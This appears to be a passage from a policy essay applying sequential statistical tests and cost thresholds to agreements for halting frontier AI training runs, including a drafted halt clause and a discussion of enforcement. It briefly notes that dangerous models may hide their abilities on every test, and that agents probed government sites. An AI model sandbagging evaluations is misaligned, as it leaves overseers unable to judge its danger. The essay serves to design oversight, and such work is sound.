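| 20% | 10% | 4.5 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 20% | 1% | about 5 to 1 | 80 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.1% | about 5 to 1 | 800 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.1% | about 20 to 1 | 950 to 1 |

If the limit on missed dangers is made a hundred times stricter, the evidence needed to find a run dangerous barely changes, but the evidence needed to clear it must be a hundred times stronger. Negotiators who insist on almost never missing a dangerous capability are therefore mainly raising the amount of proof the developer must provide before training resumes.

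With the earlier test and the 800-to-1 boundary, one flag at the start is enough to find danger, because its likelihood ratio is 8. Clearing the model takes five clean results in a row, since four favor safety by only 410 to 1. If one flag comes after the first clean result, clearing it takes six clean results in all.

The miss limit should still depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. If the prior probability of danger is 5%, evidence of about 13 to 1 in favor of safety would bring it below the 0.4% threshold in the invented example. Evidence of 800 to 1 would be about right for a prior of 75%, but requiring it when the prior is 5% would keep the run halted long after the expected losses favored resuming.

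Wald's method is popular because it is quick. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer results on average. For evidence that arrives continuously, the formulas in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) imply that Wald's test takes about half as long on average as a fixed-length test if both error rates are 5%, and a little over a third as long if both are 0.1%. Some individual tests run much longer than these averages.

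### How capability tests break the assumptions

The standard boundaries work best when each result moves the total only slightly, which *Wald-Kernel* (2015) lists as an assumption. Capability test results move it much more. In the example, one flag raises the total to 8, past the boundary of 5. The actual error rates are about 12% for needless halts and 0.06% for misses, below the permitted 20% and 0.1%, but the boundaries don't guarantee this. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) reports error rates measured in simulations because the chosen limits don't determine the actual rates. Drafters could also measure error rates in simulations, or they could require a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 for clearance, which keeps misses at or below 0.1% if the ratios are right.

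That last condition is hard to meet, because evaluators have so few models of known danger to learn from.

Multiplying the ratios also requires the test results to be independent, which they aren't if some dangerous models hide their abilities on every test. If one dangerous model in a hundred does so, clean results can never favor safety by more than 100 to 1, so no amount of testing could reach 800 to 1.

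The hypotheses also have to stay fixed. A model in training changes every day, so a clean result from March is weak evidence about the model in May, and evaluators shouldn't multiply the March and May results together. This is a good reason to stop the run during testing, so that every result is about the same model. Even with the run stopped, the hypothesis can still vary, because "dangerous" covers a range of abilities. A test that catches 80% of models able to take over a power grid might catch a much smaller share of those that can only shut down a hospital.

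### A trigger clause with an expiry date

A halt agreement could combine the two medical thresholds with a limit on time. Using the invented costs, the clause might read:

1. Evaluators may stop a run for 14 days if they put the probability of danger at 0.1% or more. They must record their grounds, which may be a test result, an incident or a required test that the developer skipped, and name the tests they will run.
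2. After those tests, they may extend the halt to 20 weeks if the probability is at least 0.4%.
3. They may extend it once more, for another 20 weeks, if the probability is at least 2%.
4. The halt then expires. Evaluators may stop the same run again only if they have new evidence.
5. The developer must provide the weights, logs, computing power and staff that the tests require. Days lost because it withheld them do not count toward any deadline.
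6. During a halt, the developer may not use the model or copies of it except for testing and repairs.

The 14-day stop requires what lawyers might call reasonable suspicion, much as the International Court of Justice orders provisional measures on a plausible claim. The standard rises to 0.4% for the extension because the evaluators have already run their tests, so the danger alone has to justify it. The 2% figure assumes rivals have overtaken the developer by then, which raises the cost of another 20 weeks to $10 billion, or 2% of the $500 billion loss the halt could avert.

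The passage of time doesn't raise the standard by itself. Money the developer has already lost shouldn't affect the next extension, because the evaluators' decision can't recover it. If every rival had stopped too, the second 20 weeks might cost no more than the first, in which case the standard should stay at 0.4%. Doctors similarly revise the therapeutic threshold as a patient gets better or worse.

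Suppose evaluators think there is a 0.3% chance that a model is dangerous. They halt training for 14 days to test it. If the result is clean, the probability falls to 0.07% and they resume training. If the test flags a danger, the probability rises to 2.4% and they extend the halt. If a separate test during the extension is clean, the probability falls to about 0.5%, which justifies keeping the run stopped until week 20 but not extending the halt again.

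Developers already have parts of such a clause. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company policies include conditions for halting development, timetables for evaluations, and plans to avoid underestimating what a model can do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from generating output in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon knew enough to replace this broad stop with narrower ones. It restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each project separately to decide whether it could resume.

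### Will a short halt stay short?

Critics of such a clause would worry that temporary halts become permanent. If an official lifts a halt and a disaster follows, the public will know whom to blame, but it is hard to show that an extension was needless. An expiry date counters this because training resumes unless the evaluators can justify another extension. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 ended within weeks, but the company had strong commercial reasons to resume, which an outside evaluator would lack.

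An expiry date can also let training resume on a dangerous model. Under the clause, training would resume after 20 weeks on a model with a 1% probability of danger, even though nobody had shown it was safe. Negotiators who find this unacceptable probably don't believe another 20 weeks would cost $10 billion, and they should lower the 2% standard accordingly. The deadline also tempts the developer to stall, so the fifth provision suspends the countdown.

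Short halts can also add up. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By late September it had stopped again, for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

The total cost can be large even when every stop is justified. Suppose evaluators stop 1,000 runs that each have a 0.1% probability of danger. On average, only one of those models is dangerous. The two-week stops cost $200 billion, and extending the halt for about 100 flagged models costs another $180 billion. The evaluators have an 80% chance of catching the dangerous model, and that chance is worth $400 billion. The policy's benefit exceeds its cost by only $20 billion, and developers with harmless models bear most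 of the losses.

An agreement could limit these low-evidence stops to, say, six weeks a year for each developer. After that, evaluators would have to test a saved copy while training continued, unless the probability of danger reached 0.4%. Some suspicious models would therefore train for a few extra weeks. But without a limit, a series of 14-day stops could add up to a long halt without ever meeting the standard of proof for one.

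Two weeks may also be too short to settle whether a model is dangerous. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, not counting analysis. If each test takes four days, evaluators can finish only three in a 14-day stop. They could find danger after one flag, but they could not collect the five clean results needed to clear the model at 800 to 1. A treaty that combined the 0.1% miss limit with a 14-day stop would have unintentionally made clearance impossible.

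A short halt is worth much less if the available test is poor. In the table, the false-alarm rate stays at 10% and the other costs are unchanged.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Probabilities at which a two-week stop is best |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10% to 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.15% to 0.65% |
| 20% | 0.38% to 0.40% |

There is almost no point in stopping to run a test that catches only 20% of dangerous models. If evaluators have no better test, they should choose between continuing and a long halt on the evidence they already have. Requiring them to name a suitable test before the stop begins would prevent two-week halts in which they learn nothing. Developers could help by preparing the tests before training starts.

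Finally, stopping the training doesn't remove the model. Employees may keep using it, a thief may copy the weights, or the developer may continue training a near-identical copy in another data center. The sixth provision forbids the developer from doing any of this, and the technology to enforce it inside a company is improving. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In September, stopping a run had taken hours. The system covers training, evaluation and other research uses, and it also stops the output if the system itself fails.

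Theft is harder to deal with, because someone who already has the weights won't obey the halt. If a halt could therefore avert only 5% of the harm, the two-week stop would be the best choice at probabilities between about 1% and 14%, instead of 0.1% and 1.6%. Weak evidence would then be less likely to justify stopping a developer with poor security, even though its model was more likely to be stolen. The agreement should require developers to set up secure storage for the weights before training begins.
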